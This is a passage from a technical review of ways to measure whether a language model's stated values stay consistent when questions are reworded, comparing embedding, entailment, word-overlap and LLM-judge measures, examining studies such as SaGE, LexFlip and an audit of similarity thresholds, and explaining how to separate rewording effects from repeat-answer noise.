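The best evidence for entailment comes from the Chain of Guidance study, where its agreement with human raters was 0.73, compared with 0.55 for a classifier trained to recognise paraphrases. With only 100 pairs of answers, the true value for entailment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.81. The pairs may also have been easy to judge, because Chain of Guidance prompts the model to choose its final answer from a short list, so many answers were probably either identical or clearly different. This would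 help explain why the volunteers agreed so closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.9).

The researchers left BERTScore out of the human comparison after finding that its values were uniformly high and hardly differed between models. This is a good reason not to compare models by their average BERTScore, but a measure whose scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.95 can still rank pairs correctly.

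### SaGE

Only one of the four studies concerns moral opinions. It tested four measures, and its own, SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy), had the highest correlation with human raters. For that study, Bonagiri and colleagues took 10,000 moral questions from an existing dataset and had the model Vicuna-13B write five rewordings of each. They kept rewordings that scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure of paraphrase quality. Eleven models, ranging in size from OPT-125M to GPT-4, then answered the questions.

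SaGE gives each question a single score in three steps:

1. An encoder trained on entailment data turns each of the *n* answers into a vector, and the software computes the cosine *s*ᵢⱼ for every pair.
2. The software adds up each answer's similarities to all the answers and divides by the total for the whole set. This gives each answer a share *p*ᵢ, and the shares add up to 1.
3. It computes the entropy of the shares and multiplies it by λ, a measure of the average similarity.

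The paper prints the formulas as

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}} \qquad I = \lambda \sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad \mathrm{SaGE} = 1 - \frac{I}{\ln n}$$

with λ equal to the sum of all the similarities divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

These formulas can't have produced the paper's results. The logarithm of a share is negative, so *I* is negative whenever the average similarity is positive, and SaGE is always above 1. But the paper reports scores from 0.24 to 0.68 for the models' answers. Entropy normally has a minus sign in front of the sum, but adding one here would reverse the scale, because more similar answers would have a higher λ and so a lower score. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025), a thesis by the paper's first author, repeats the formulas unchanged.

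*Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), a short earlier version of the work, has a formula that correctly gives more consistent answers higher scores. It replaces each similarity with the cosine distance, 1 − *s*ᵢⱼ, multiplies the average distance by the entropy, and subtracts the result from 1, so answers that are close together score near 1. Before using any implementation of SaGE, an evaluator should run it on near-identical answers and on unrelated ones to check which get the higher score.

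Even with a corrected formula, the entropy contributes very little. Suppose four answers have a cosine of 0.9 with one another, and a fifth has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them. Counting each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, the similarities add up to 4.0 for each of the first four answers and 2.2 for the fifth, or 0.22 and 0.12 of the total. The entropy of these shares is 1.587, which is 1.4% below the maximum of ln 5 that five identical answers would reach. The average cosine between different answers is 0.66, which is 34% below the value of 1 for identical answers.

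With distances, the entropy has a larger effect, but in the wrong direction. The same five answers have an average distance of 0.34 and an entropy that is 0.93 of its maximum. Dividing the entropy by its maximum gives a score of 1 − 0.34 × 0.93, or 0.68. Five answers that were all 0.34 apart would score 0.66, so the set with a clear outlier scores as slightly more consistent than a set with the same average distance and no outlier.

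In practice, SaGE is close to an average cosine, so it will probably also miss an added "not". The paper doesn't compare SaGE with a plain average cosine from the same encoder, so SaGE's lead of 0.04 over BERTScore could come from the encoder rather than the entropy.

The researchers turned the human raters' yes-or-no labels for each question into an entropy and correlated the measures with it, but they don't specify exactly how they calculated the entropy. If they used the shares of "yes" and "no", it would be 0 whether all the pairs were equivalent or none were.

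The two versions report identical correlations for answers but describe the human study differently. The earlier version reports 1,000 questions and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, and the later one reports 500 items and an alpha of 0.87. They also give the same scores to opposite models, with the top score of 0.681 going to GPT-4 in the earlier version and to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the later one. The later version presents the older model's lead as a finding. The ranking of the measures may well be right, but it needs replication before an evaluator relies on it.

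Bonagiri and colleagues also tried comparing the principles behind the answers instead of the answers. They used a language model to turn each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about right and wrong. Comparing these rules raised SaGE's correlation with the human labels from 0.56 to 0.59. This method suits stated values because it removes examples and other details that don't affect the commitment. But they prompted the model to make each rule general and as concise as possible, so A, D and F ("I will tell users the truth unless it upsets them") could all turn into "You should tell people the truth."

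Using the rules also changed which model scored highest. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.68 to 0.48, and Llama 2 13B ranked first at 0.58. The researchers acknowledge that the rules may add inconsistency because a language model wrote them.

### Repeated prompts and long answers

Word overlap agrees well with human raters in the study by Wu and colleagues partly because the models answered the same prompt each time. A model that repeats an answer often reuses whole phrases, and about a third of the 4,500 pairs were duplicates that needed no separate rating. When most of the wording stays the same, a changed word is more likely to mean a changed fact. Reworded prompts lead to answers with more varied wording. In the moral answers that Bonagiri and colleagues collected, average BLEU was below 0.09 for every model, so BLEU has little room to separate good matches from bad ones.

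When a model answered the same moral question five times, its consistency fell as the temperature setting rose, but when it answered five rewordings of the question, its consistency hardly changed. Correlations with human ratings found using repeated prompts therefore may not hold for reworded ones.

Half of the prompts that Wu and colleagues used were reading-comprehension questions, and the other half were real prompts from users of a chatbot website. All four measures agreed better with people on the reading questions. The researchers leave the cause open, but sorting their results by average answer length suggests that length also affects agreement.

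| Prompts | Model | Average answer length (tokens) | Correlations of the four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Llama | 19 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Reading questions | Gemma | 19 | 0.82–0.83 |
| User prompts | Gemma | 37 | 0.58–0.68 |
| User prompts | Llama | 46 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Reading questions | Mistral | 49 | 0.53–0.66 |
| User prompts | Mistral | 134 | 0.51–0.57 |

Mistral's answers to the reading questions were as long as the other models' answers to user prompts, and the measures agreed with human raters about equally well on both. The models answered different prompts, so length may not be the only thing that affects agreement. But open answers about values are often several paragraphs long, so an evaluator should expect correlations nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

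When a user prompt asked for a recipe for a unique dessert, people rated the consistency of Mistral's ten answers at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the USE score was 0.63. All the answers were dessert recipes, which was enough for a fairly high cosine similarity, but people noticed that the desserts were different. An evaluator who asks about honesty could have the same problem, because every answer will be about honesty even if the stated values differ.

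### Why length predicts the law students' ratings

In FrJUDGE, the difference in length between the original and simplified texts has a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings, higher than the human ceiling of 0.60 and well above the 0.48 of the best embedding measure. Baral attributes this to the scoring rules. The students took off a point for each error, and the most common error was omission. The shorter a simplification is relative to the original, the more it has probably omitted.

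Length is a poor guide to stated values. E ("I may tell users the truth") has as many words as A, so a length measure would score them as a perfect match. C and D each have one more word than A, and B ("Everyone who asks me gets an honest answer") has two more, so the measure would rate B, the faithful rewording, as less similar to A than the reversal is.

The judge's correlation of 0.76 also needs some caution, because Baral gave the model a rubric reconstructed from the one the students had followed, including the deduction for each error. A judge with that rubric can reproduce the students' scoring habits as well as their understanding of the texts. Still, the result shows that a model can follow a detailed rubric closely enough to predict the average score of five experts.

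The gap between entailment (0.40) and the best embedding measure (0.48) is too small to say with much confidence which agrees better with human raters. Baral repeated the comparison on ten random samples of 89 passages, and each of these correlations typically varied by 0.07 or 0.08 between samples. Changing the encoder made a bigger difference. BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.48 with one French language model, FlauBERT, and 0.29 with another, CamemBERTv2.

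### High correlations can hide missed reversals

A correlation summarises a whole sample, so rare errors have little effect on it even when they are severe. For example, people might rate five reversals as the least similar of 100 pairs of answers. If a measure ranks those five as the most similar but puts the other 95 in the same order as people do, its Spearman correlation with the human ratings is still 0.71, the same as BERTScore's in the study by Wu and colleagues. With two reversals instead of five, the correlation would be 0.88.

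None of the correlations in the four studies separates reversals from other differences. In FrJUDGE most errors are omissions, and repeated answers to a reading question will more often differ in detail than contradict each other. A measure's overall correlation with human ratings is therefore weak evidence of whether it detects reversals. To find out, an evaluator needs a sample with many reversals, or a separate score for them.

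The studies also don't show which type of measure is best, because no two of them tested the same set. *SaGE*, the study closest to an evaluation of stated values, includes no entailment measure, and the Chain of Guidance study reports no human correlation for embeddings. Wu and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which relies on entailment, but only for how well each answer matched the other nine. It agreed with human raters less well than USE, which reached 0.80. This result is compatible with the strong result for entailment in the Chain of Guidance study, because semantic entropy records only whether answers fall into the same group, while the raters gave graded ratings.

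### Choosing the odd one out

People find it easier to compare texts than to place them on a scale. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, therefore showed experienced teachers three texts at a time and asked which was the most different. Some were comments on pupils' mathematical reasoning, and others were feedback on essays. Language models wrote some of the texts, and teachers wrote the rest. The texts averaged about 140 words and had no single correct version, so they resemble open answers about values more than short factual answers do. The teachers judged the texts by a specific criterion, such as what change the feedback recommends, and could ignore tone and style.

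The researchers compared 36 automatic methods with 1,098 of these choices. For each set of three, they worked out how likely a method was to pick each text and measured how far these probabilities were from the teachers' choices, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{x} \left( \sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)} \right)^2}$$

Here *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the teachers and the method, respectively, pick text *x*. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, and the maximum distance is 1.

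| Method | Comments on reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings, OpenAI's ada | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Language-model judge, GPT-4.1 | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The judge did best on both kinds of text, while the embeddings did little better than assigning equal probabilities. But the calculation puts embeddings at a disadvantage. A judge picks one text, while the researchers had to convert cosines into probabilities by giving each text a probability proportional to the similarity of the other two. If the matching pair has a cosine of 0.9 and the other two pairs have 0.8, the odd one out gets a probability of 0.9/2.5, or 0.36. Even if an encoder ranked every set correctly, cosines like these would put it at a distance of 0.63 from a teacher who was certain, compared with 0.65 for equal probabilities.

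Other evidence from the study supports the low ranking of embeddings. The researchers tried removing the components that vary most across the texts' vectors, which often spreads cosines further apart, but the results on the comments about reasoning stayed close to chance. They also rewrote two informal comments in a more formal style without changing the content. The similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17 to 82%, while those from two judges changed by 5% or less. This suggests that embeddings partly measure style, although two comments are a small sample.

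The judge was still far from matching the teachers. In the comments on reasoning, GPT-4.1 picked the same text as most of the teachers 71% of the time when they found the choice easy, but only 44% of the time when they found it hard, which is not much above the 33% expected from guessing. Asking the judge to score the similarity of each pair worked less well than asking it to pick the odd one out. The researchers recommend using judges to reduce the amount of text people have to read, not to replace the readers.

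Evaluators of stated values could use the format of *IDEAlign*, although the paper didn't test entailment or texts about values. A rater who is asked which of A, C (the reversal) and D (the weakening) takes a different position should choose C, and a measure agrees if it scores A and D as the most similar pair. Such sets directly test whether a measure treats a reversal as a bigger change than a weakening, and raters don't have to score how much a "not" or a "usually" changes an answer.

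## What happens when the meaning changes but the wording barely does

A measure can correlate well with human ratings and still miss most reversals, so several researchers have tested reversals directly. They take a sentence, edit a word or two to change its meaning, and see how far the measure's score falls. The results depend heavily on what they compare the edited sentences with.

### Why natural test pairs mislead

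A reversal of A ("I will tell users the truth") usually keeps most of its words, as C does, while a faithful rewording such as B may share none of them. Across pairs written this way, wording and meaning vary together (they are *confounded*), so a test can't show which one a measure responds to.

Scott Frias encountered this problem in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of software that accepts two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity is above a fixed threshold. In the audit's test material, reversals had an average token Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full rewordings.

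Frias first compared these close reversals with the distant rewordings, using nine encoder configurations (seven encoders, two with more than one setting) on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the AUROC was exactly 0, meaning every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewording. In the other five, it was at most 0.04. A measure that only counts shared words would get the same result, so this test can't show whether the encoders respond to meaning at all.

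The confound also misled Frias. An early version of the audit claimed that rewording a sentence moves its embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing its meaning does, and this held in all 180 comparisons. Frias dropped the claim after comparing reversals and rewordings with equal word overlap, because the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of those 36 comparisons.

### The two-by-two design

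Testing all four combinations of meaning (same or opposite) and word overlap (high or low) fixes this problem. The table shows one set for A, with each sentence's token Jaccard score in brackets.

| | High overlap with A | Low overlap with A |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | "I will tell all users the truth." (0.86) | "Everyone who asks me gets an honest answer." (0) |
| **Opposite meaning** | "I will not tell users the truth." (0.86) | "Everyone who asks me gets a dishonest answer." (0) |

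Two sentences in the same column have different meanings but the same token overlap, so only a measure that responds to meaning can rank them correctly. Token Jaccard scores them equally, giving it an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. In the natural comparison, between the top right and bottom left sentences, token Jaccard always ranks the pair wrongly, so its AUROC is 0.

Frias built ten sets like this for each task, or 80 pairs in total. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses make the same claim and whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. With overlap balanced, the nine configurations had AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815. The audited software's encoder was close to guessing on both tasks, at 0.535 and 0.440.

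The best encoders did well at telling reversals from paraphrases even when both shared most of their words with the original. The open encoders BGE and mxbai had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 on this comparison. These figures are imprecise because each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind. The plausible range for the 0.90 result was 0.73 to 1.00, and in 10 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, the results don't rule out chance performance.

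The balanced test shows whether an encoder's vectors distinguish reversals from rewordings, but not how the measure will perform on real answers, where the natural pattern is likely to return. An evaluator therefore needs both tests.

### Why encoders differ

Whether an encoder detects negation depends heavily on its training data. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made several small edits to each, such as replacing a word with a synonym or negating the sentence. Both of these edits keep nearly all the words, so comparing them also separates the effect of meaning from that of word overlap.

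Encoders trained only on questions and answers hardly reacted to negation, perhaps because a negated answer still answers the question. Nearly all those trained on paraphrases and NLI data gave negated sentences much lower scores. A third group was trained on 1.17 billion pairs of many kinds, only 0.24% of them from NLI data. Most of these encoders rated the negated sentence as closer to the original than the version with a synonym was. Encoders with almost identical results on standard similarity tests could respond very differently to negation, so those results are a poor guide to choosing one.

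Newer and larger encoders still have trouble with some small edits. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested two embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. A model passed if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

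Both models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but they did poorly on image captions in which only an attribute (such as a colour) or a relation (such as who does what to whom) changed. Stated values can differ in the same way. "I should be honest with users" and "Users should be honest with me" share most of their words, but only the first commits the model to being honest.

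### Fixed thresholds

An encoder that ranks pairs fairly well can still fail as a yes-or-no test. Frias tried five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, that developers had recommended or built into software, and measured *balanced accuracy* at each. This is the average of the share of same-meaning pairs accepted and the share of opposite-meaning pairs rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. No configuration exceeded 0.700 at any threshold, and the median was 0.525.

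The best similarity threshold depends on how many words the two texts share. The best threshold for high-overlap pairs differed from the best one for low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task, so no single threshold is best for both groups.

The audited software accepted a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60. Frias tested it with 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it accepted all of them. The lowest similarity was 0.832. One edit, to an instruction about trial participants with chest tightness, changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

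Frias tried to account for word overlap by fitting a formula that combined cosine similarity with token Jaccard, and had predicted that it would work. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one collection of edited instructions but 0.533 on a second, which another session of a language model had written without access to the first. The two collections differed in how wording related to meaning. An evaluator who tunes a measure on their own examples could run into the same problem, because the models under test will reword their answers differently.

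### LexFlip: one-word edits to legal sentences

Baral's larger test, LexFlip, covers all the main types of pairwise measure. Baral took French sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and made one small edit to each that changes its legal effect. Some edits replace *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") or the reverse. Others remove a negation, multiply an amount by ten, or swap the insurer and the insured. The 373 pairs have an average token Jaccard of 0.93.

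Measures use different parts of their scales, so the test reports how much of its own range each measure uses on the edit. If *m* is the measure, *s* the original sentence, *s*′ the edited one and *u* an unrelated sentence from the same statutes, then

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s, s) - m(s, s')}{m(s, s) - m(s, u)}$$

with each score averaged over all the sentences. A margin of 0 means that the edit made no difference, and a margin of 1 means that the edited sentence scored as low as an unrelated one. For one version of BERTScore, identical pairs averaged 1.000, edited pairs 0.982 and unrelated pairs 0.193. The margin is (1.000 − 0.982)/(1.000 − 0.193), or 0.022, so reversing the law used about 2% of the measure's range.

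| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Embeddings, highest of seven | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| Embeddings, lowest of seven | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

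All seven embedding measures, including the BERTScore versions, were less sensitive to the change in meaning than a simple count of shared words. The difference in length had the lowest margin, although it had predicted the law students' ratings better than any embedding or entailment measure.

Entailment had by far the highest margin, but it scored only 0.784 on identical sentences. The classifier assigned a probability of at least 99% to a sentence implying itself for just 1.3% of the sentences. Some researchers require a measure to give identical texts the top score, and that rule would have excluded entailment, the most sensitive measure in the test. Still, an evaluator who expects unchanged answers to score near 1 would misread 0.78 as a partial change. Scoring some answers against themselves first shows what score a given classifier gives to unchanged answers.

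### The judge's prompt and the order of the answers

The judge in LexFlip was a DeepSeek model that followed the law students' rubric. It scored identical pairs 10 out of 10 and unrelated pairs 1.06, but still gave the edited sentences 6.69. The rubric counts a reversed clause as one error, so reversing a clause lowers the score only a little.

Baral confirmed that the rubric was part of the problem. The judge's margin was 0.421 with the rubric and 0.687 with a plainer instruction that left out the list of error types. Running the same prompt again changed the margin by only 0.002. The paper doesn't explain why the rubric's margin is 0.421 here and 0.370 in the main results, but that gap is much smaller than the effect of the prompt. With the plainer prompt, the judge did about as well as entailment.

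The judge's scores also depended on the direction of the change. The average score was 4.72 out of 10 when "must" became "may", and 8.02 when "may" became "must". Losing a duty may be more serious than gaining one, but the meaning changes in both cases. An evaluator who compared A with E ("I may tell users the truth") could therefore find a large or a small change depending on which answer came first. Scoring the pair in both orders and keeping the lower score avoids this.

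### Two conflicting results for entailment

Frias found that entailment wasn't a reliable replacement for cosine, although LexFlip's results suggest that entailment is the best measure for catching small edits. An NLI classifier had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first collection of edited instructions and 0.533 on the separately written one. The plausible range for the second figure, from 0.36 to 0.71, includes 0.5, which is the score expected from guessing.

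LexFlip contains identical, edited and unrelated sentences, but no faithful rewordings. A classifier that lowered its score whenever any word changed would therefore get a high margin, even if it couldn't distinguish changing "must" to "may" from changing "must" to "has to". Such a classifier would fail on Frias's collections, which do contain faithful rewordings.

*Compared to What?* (2026) examines studies that edit one detail of a prompt and attribute any change in a model's output to that detail. It compares each edit's effect with that of a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests in one medical dataset still showed a significant effect. Baral acknowledges that LexFlip needs a similar control.

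Chen and Eger included rewordings in their test, and their NLI classifiers still did well, although word overlap favoured the altered sentences. They also explain why Karpinska and colleagues found accuracies above 95% for recent similarity measures. Karpinska's study compared a translation with a damaged copy of itself, so it didn't test whether the measures would score a heavily reworded sentence with the same meaning above a similarly worded one with the opposite meaning.

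The kinds of edit may also explain some of the conflict. Baral notes that LexFlip consists largely of changes to negation, modal verbs and quantifiers, which resemble the examples in NLI training data. The high margin could therefore reflect familiarity with these patterns rather than a general ability to recognise changed meaning. Frias's lower result on separately written text fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

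Chance is another possible explanation, because Frias's first collection has only 5 faithful rewordings and the second has 10. One language model wrote the audit's material, mostly as short instructions for software or clinical work, and one annotator labeled it. LexFlip is much larger, but its edits come from templates, and Baral decided which ones change the law without asking lawyers to check.

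Together, the results show that NLI classifiers react strongly to many one-word reversals. Whether they also avoid flagging faithful rewordings as contradictions depends on the text. The risk of a false contradiction is higher when the rewording contains a negation, such as "I will not lie to users". *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested an NLI model on summaries reworded in several ways that were meant to preserve the facts. The model rarely flagged contradictions in most versions, but it flagged more in those that used negation. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the facts had changed.

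### Modal verbs and hedges

Changes in strength can be harder to detect than negation. Frias measured how well the audited software's cosine separated each type of edit from faithful rewordings. The AUROC for negation was 0.433 on the first collection and 0.442 on the second. For "must" weakened to "should", it was 0.000 and 0.125, so the weakened instruction nearly always scored higher than a faithful rewording. These collections don't balance overlap, and each type of edit has few examples, so the figures are better evidence about the deployed measure than about what the encoder can represent.

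LexFlip supports the same conclusion. Averaged over all 13 measures, the margin was 0.333 for removing a negation, 0.241 for changing "must" to "may" and 0.167 for changing "may" to "must". More than half of the 13 measures compare embeddings, so these averages don't show how entailment alone handles modal verbs.

The classifier in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) labeled many pairs of clauses with "shall" and "may" as implying each other, so a test of entailment in both directions would call them equivalent. It gave entailment a higher probability when the clause with "shall" came first, as it should, so the probabilities contained information that the labels lost. The classifier failed to find these relations when a clause used "will", the verb in A.

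*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) warns that NLI models can also mistake hedges such as "almost impossible" for contradictions. Its own prompt for a language-model judge is too lenient for evaluating values, because it instructs the judge to ignore expressions of uncertainty. One of the prompt's examples treats "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" as equivalent to "Bill Clinton". With that instruction, a judge could accept "I doubt that I will tell users the truth" as a match for A.

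Judges do much better when asked about strength. The edited scientific findings in *From 'May' to 'Is'* usually differ from the originals by two to six words. GPT-5.4-mini compared each edited sentence with the original in both orders and picked the more certain one. It was right for 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It was less reliable on 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, rating 62 as ties, picking one sentence as more certain in 13, and giving inconsistent verdicts on the other 25.

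Scoring the sentences one at a time worked badly. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano rated each sentence's certainty from 0 to 1, and the median difference between original and edited versions was about zero. When it saw both versions together, it found 52 of the weakened sentences and 69 of the strengthened ones, so its size doesn't fully explain the failure. If two separately coded answers get the same strength code, an evaluator can still ask a judge which is firmer.

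### Eighteen measures, and whether Euclidean distance helps

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, compared 18 measures on 5,068 pairs of texts or computer programs. The texts were programming questions that a tool had edited, for example by inserting a negation or by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms. BERTScore averaged 0.92 for synonyms and 0.95 for both negations and antonyms, so it rated opposites as more similar than synonyms. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave 0.72 for synonyms and less than 0.30 for negations and antonyms.

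The comparison has the same confound that Frias describes. BLEU averaged 0.44 for the synonym pairs and 0.79 for the negated ones, so the negated texts kept far more of the original wording. BERTScore's result may partly reflect that difference. GPT-4o's result is more impressive because it ranked the pairs correctly even though the negated texts overlapped more with the originals.

The researchers also claim that part of the problem is cosine similarity itself. They report that using Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, improved results for program code by 24 to 66% with the encoder CodeBERT. If vectors *u* and *v* both have length 1, however, the two measures are directly related:

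$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\, u \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

In the paper's CodeBERT results, the dot product *u* · *v* equals the cosine in every category, as it does for vectors of length 1. For such vectors, a higher cosine always means a shorter distance. Cosines of 0.96 and 0.80, for example, correspond to distances of 0.28 and 0.63. Switching from cosine to distance therefore can't change which of two pairs is closer.

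The average scores, which the researchers converted so that higher means more similar, show where the improvement comes from.

| CodeBERT | Equivalent programs | Programs altered to behave differently | Unrelated programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.966 |
| Euclidean | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.331 |

With Euclidean distance, the score fell 24% for altered programs (from 0.999 to 0.758) and 66% for unrelated ones (from 0.966 to 0.331), but it also fell 31% for equivalent programs. Altered programs still score higher than equivalent ones, so Euclidean distance is no better at telling the two apart. The paper doesn't specify how it converted distances into scores. If it used vectors of other lengths, some individual pairs could rank differently, but the averages keep the same order.

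For ordinary text, switching from cosine to Euclidean distance brought no improvement, even by the paper's standard. Negated and antonym pairs scored the same or up to 0.03 higher.

The paper's advice on prompts has a similar flaw. It recommends simple prompts because they gave the lowest scores to texts with different meanings. With GPT-4o and the simple prompt, negated and antonym pairs averaged about 0.30 and synonym pairs 0.79. When the prompt included examples, the averages were about 0.21 and 0.85, so the gap between same and opposite meanings was wider, at 0.64 compared with 0.50.

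### Where each measure fails

The table summarises how the measures handle small edits. Numbers without a stated scale are AUROCs, and "not tested" means none of the studies described so far isolated that kind of edit. The last column has almost no results. Frias tested deleting a constraint, which the audited software's cosine detected no better than chance. Adding an exception such as "unless it upsets them" is a different edit, and until someone tests it, an evaluator should write pairs like A and F and check them by hand.

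| Measure | Negation | Hedging | Modal change | Added exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Fails: C scores far above B | Fails: D scores the same as C (Jaccard 0.86) | Fails: E scores far above B | Not tested; F scores above B in the worked example |
| Embeddings | Usually fails; the best encoders reach 0.79–0.90 on reversals at equal overlap | Usually fails: median cosine near 1 after hedging edits | Fails in the deployed system: 0.000 and 0.125 for "must" to "should" | Not tested; deleting a constraint gave 0.480 and 0.467 |
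| Entailment | Often works, but may flag faithful rewordings that contain "not" | Little tested; may mistake strong hedges for contradictions | Mixed: may label "shall" and "may" as equivalent | Not tested |
| Language-model judge | Usually works: under 0.30 out of 1 for negated text | Works if asked which text is more certain: 99 and 91 of 100 | Reacts, but unequally: 4.72 and 8.02 out of 10 | Not tested |
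| Separate scoring of each answer | Not tested on one-word edits | Fails on small edits: median difference near 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

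## From pair scores to a claim that values changed

Even a measure that catches every kind of edit only produces a score for each pair of answers. Before claiming that a new wording changed a model's stated values, an evaluator has to show that the answers differ more than they would have if the wording had stayed the same, and that the measure's errors don't explain the difference.

### The noise floor

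The *noise floor* is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt again. To measure it, the evaluator sends each wording of a question several times in new conversations and averages the scores for pairs of answers to the same wording. The evaluator then averages the scores for pairs of answers to different wordings of that question. The difference between the two averages shows how much the wording affects the answers.

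Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the first of these averages for 25 models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had each model answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then averaged the cosine similarity between its answers to each request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and was 0.8 or lower in the other 21%, even though the wording never changed. An average of 0.78 across rewordings could therefore mean that rewording changed the answers noticeably or that it had no effect.

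Two answers can have a similarity of 0.78 without sharing an idea. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They used the same encoder to compare answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

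An evaluator of stated values can create a similar reference by writing opposing answers to each question. If answers for and against honesty have a similarity score of 0.75, an average score of 0.78 across rewordings is weak evidence that the model kept its position.

When answers have stance codes, simple arithmetic gives the noise floor. If a model supports honesty in a share *p* of its answers to a prompt, two of those answers disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a model that supports honesty 90% of the time and otherwise opposes it, that is 18%. If support is *p* under one wording and *q* under another, subtracting the average noise floor from the disagreement between wordings leaves

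$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If support falls from 90% under one wording to 70% under another, 34% of pairs across the two wordings disagree, compared with an average noise floor of 30%. Because this 20-percentage-point drop raises disagreement by only 4 points, evaluators should report the level of support under each wording as well as the pair score.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured a noise floor for moral verdicts. Four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. When the models judged the same text again, 4 to 13% of verdicts changed. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, so the edits had little or no detectable effect. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, well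 above the noise floor.

The verdicts also depended on the instructions. When prompts asked for the same fixed verdicts but differed in details such as whether the explanation came first, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. An evaluator should therefore use the same output format to measure the noise floor and the effect of rewording.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, subtract the noise directly. They placed nine frontier models in simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant with a leak, and recorded how often each model took a particular action. Each version of a situation had five wordings, with 100 runs per wording. If *p*ₖ is the rate for wording *k*, *p̄* the average rate, *K* the number of wordings and *n* the number of runs per wording, the variance due to wording is

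$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar{p})^2 - \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}\right)$$

The last term is the variance that chance alone would produce. Suppose a model supports honesty in 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90% of its answers to five wordings. The observed variance is 0.00625. With 20 answers per wording, chance would produce 0.008, so the formula gives 0 and the 20-point range is not evidence of a difference between wordings. With 100 answers per wording, chance would produce 0.0016, and the remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between wordings.

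Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone moved the rate by as much as 99 percentage points, a difference too large to be due to chance with 100 runs per wording. They measured actions in a simulation rather than stated values, but the formula works for either.

Another option is to remove the noise by making the model always choose the most probable next token, as *Hallucinations Live in Variance* recommends. This takes less computation, but it can exaggerate small changes. A model whose probability of favoring honesty falls from 51% to 49% would appear to reverse its position completely.

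### Comparing a framing or persona with harmless rewording

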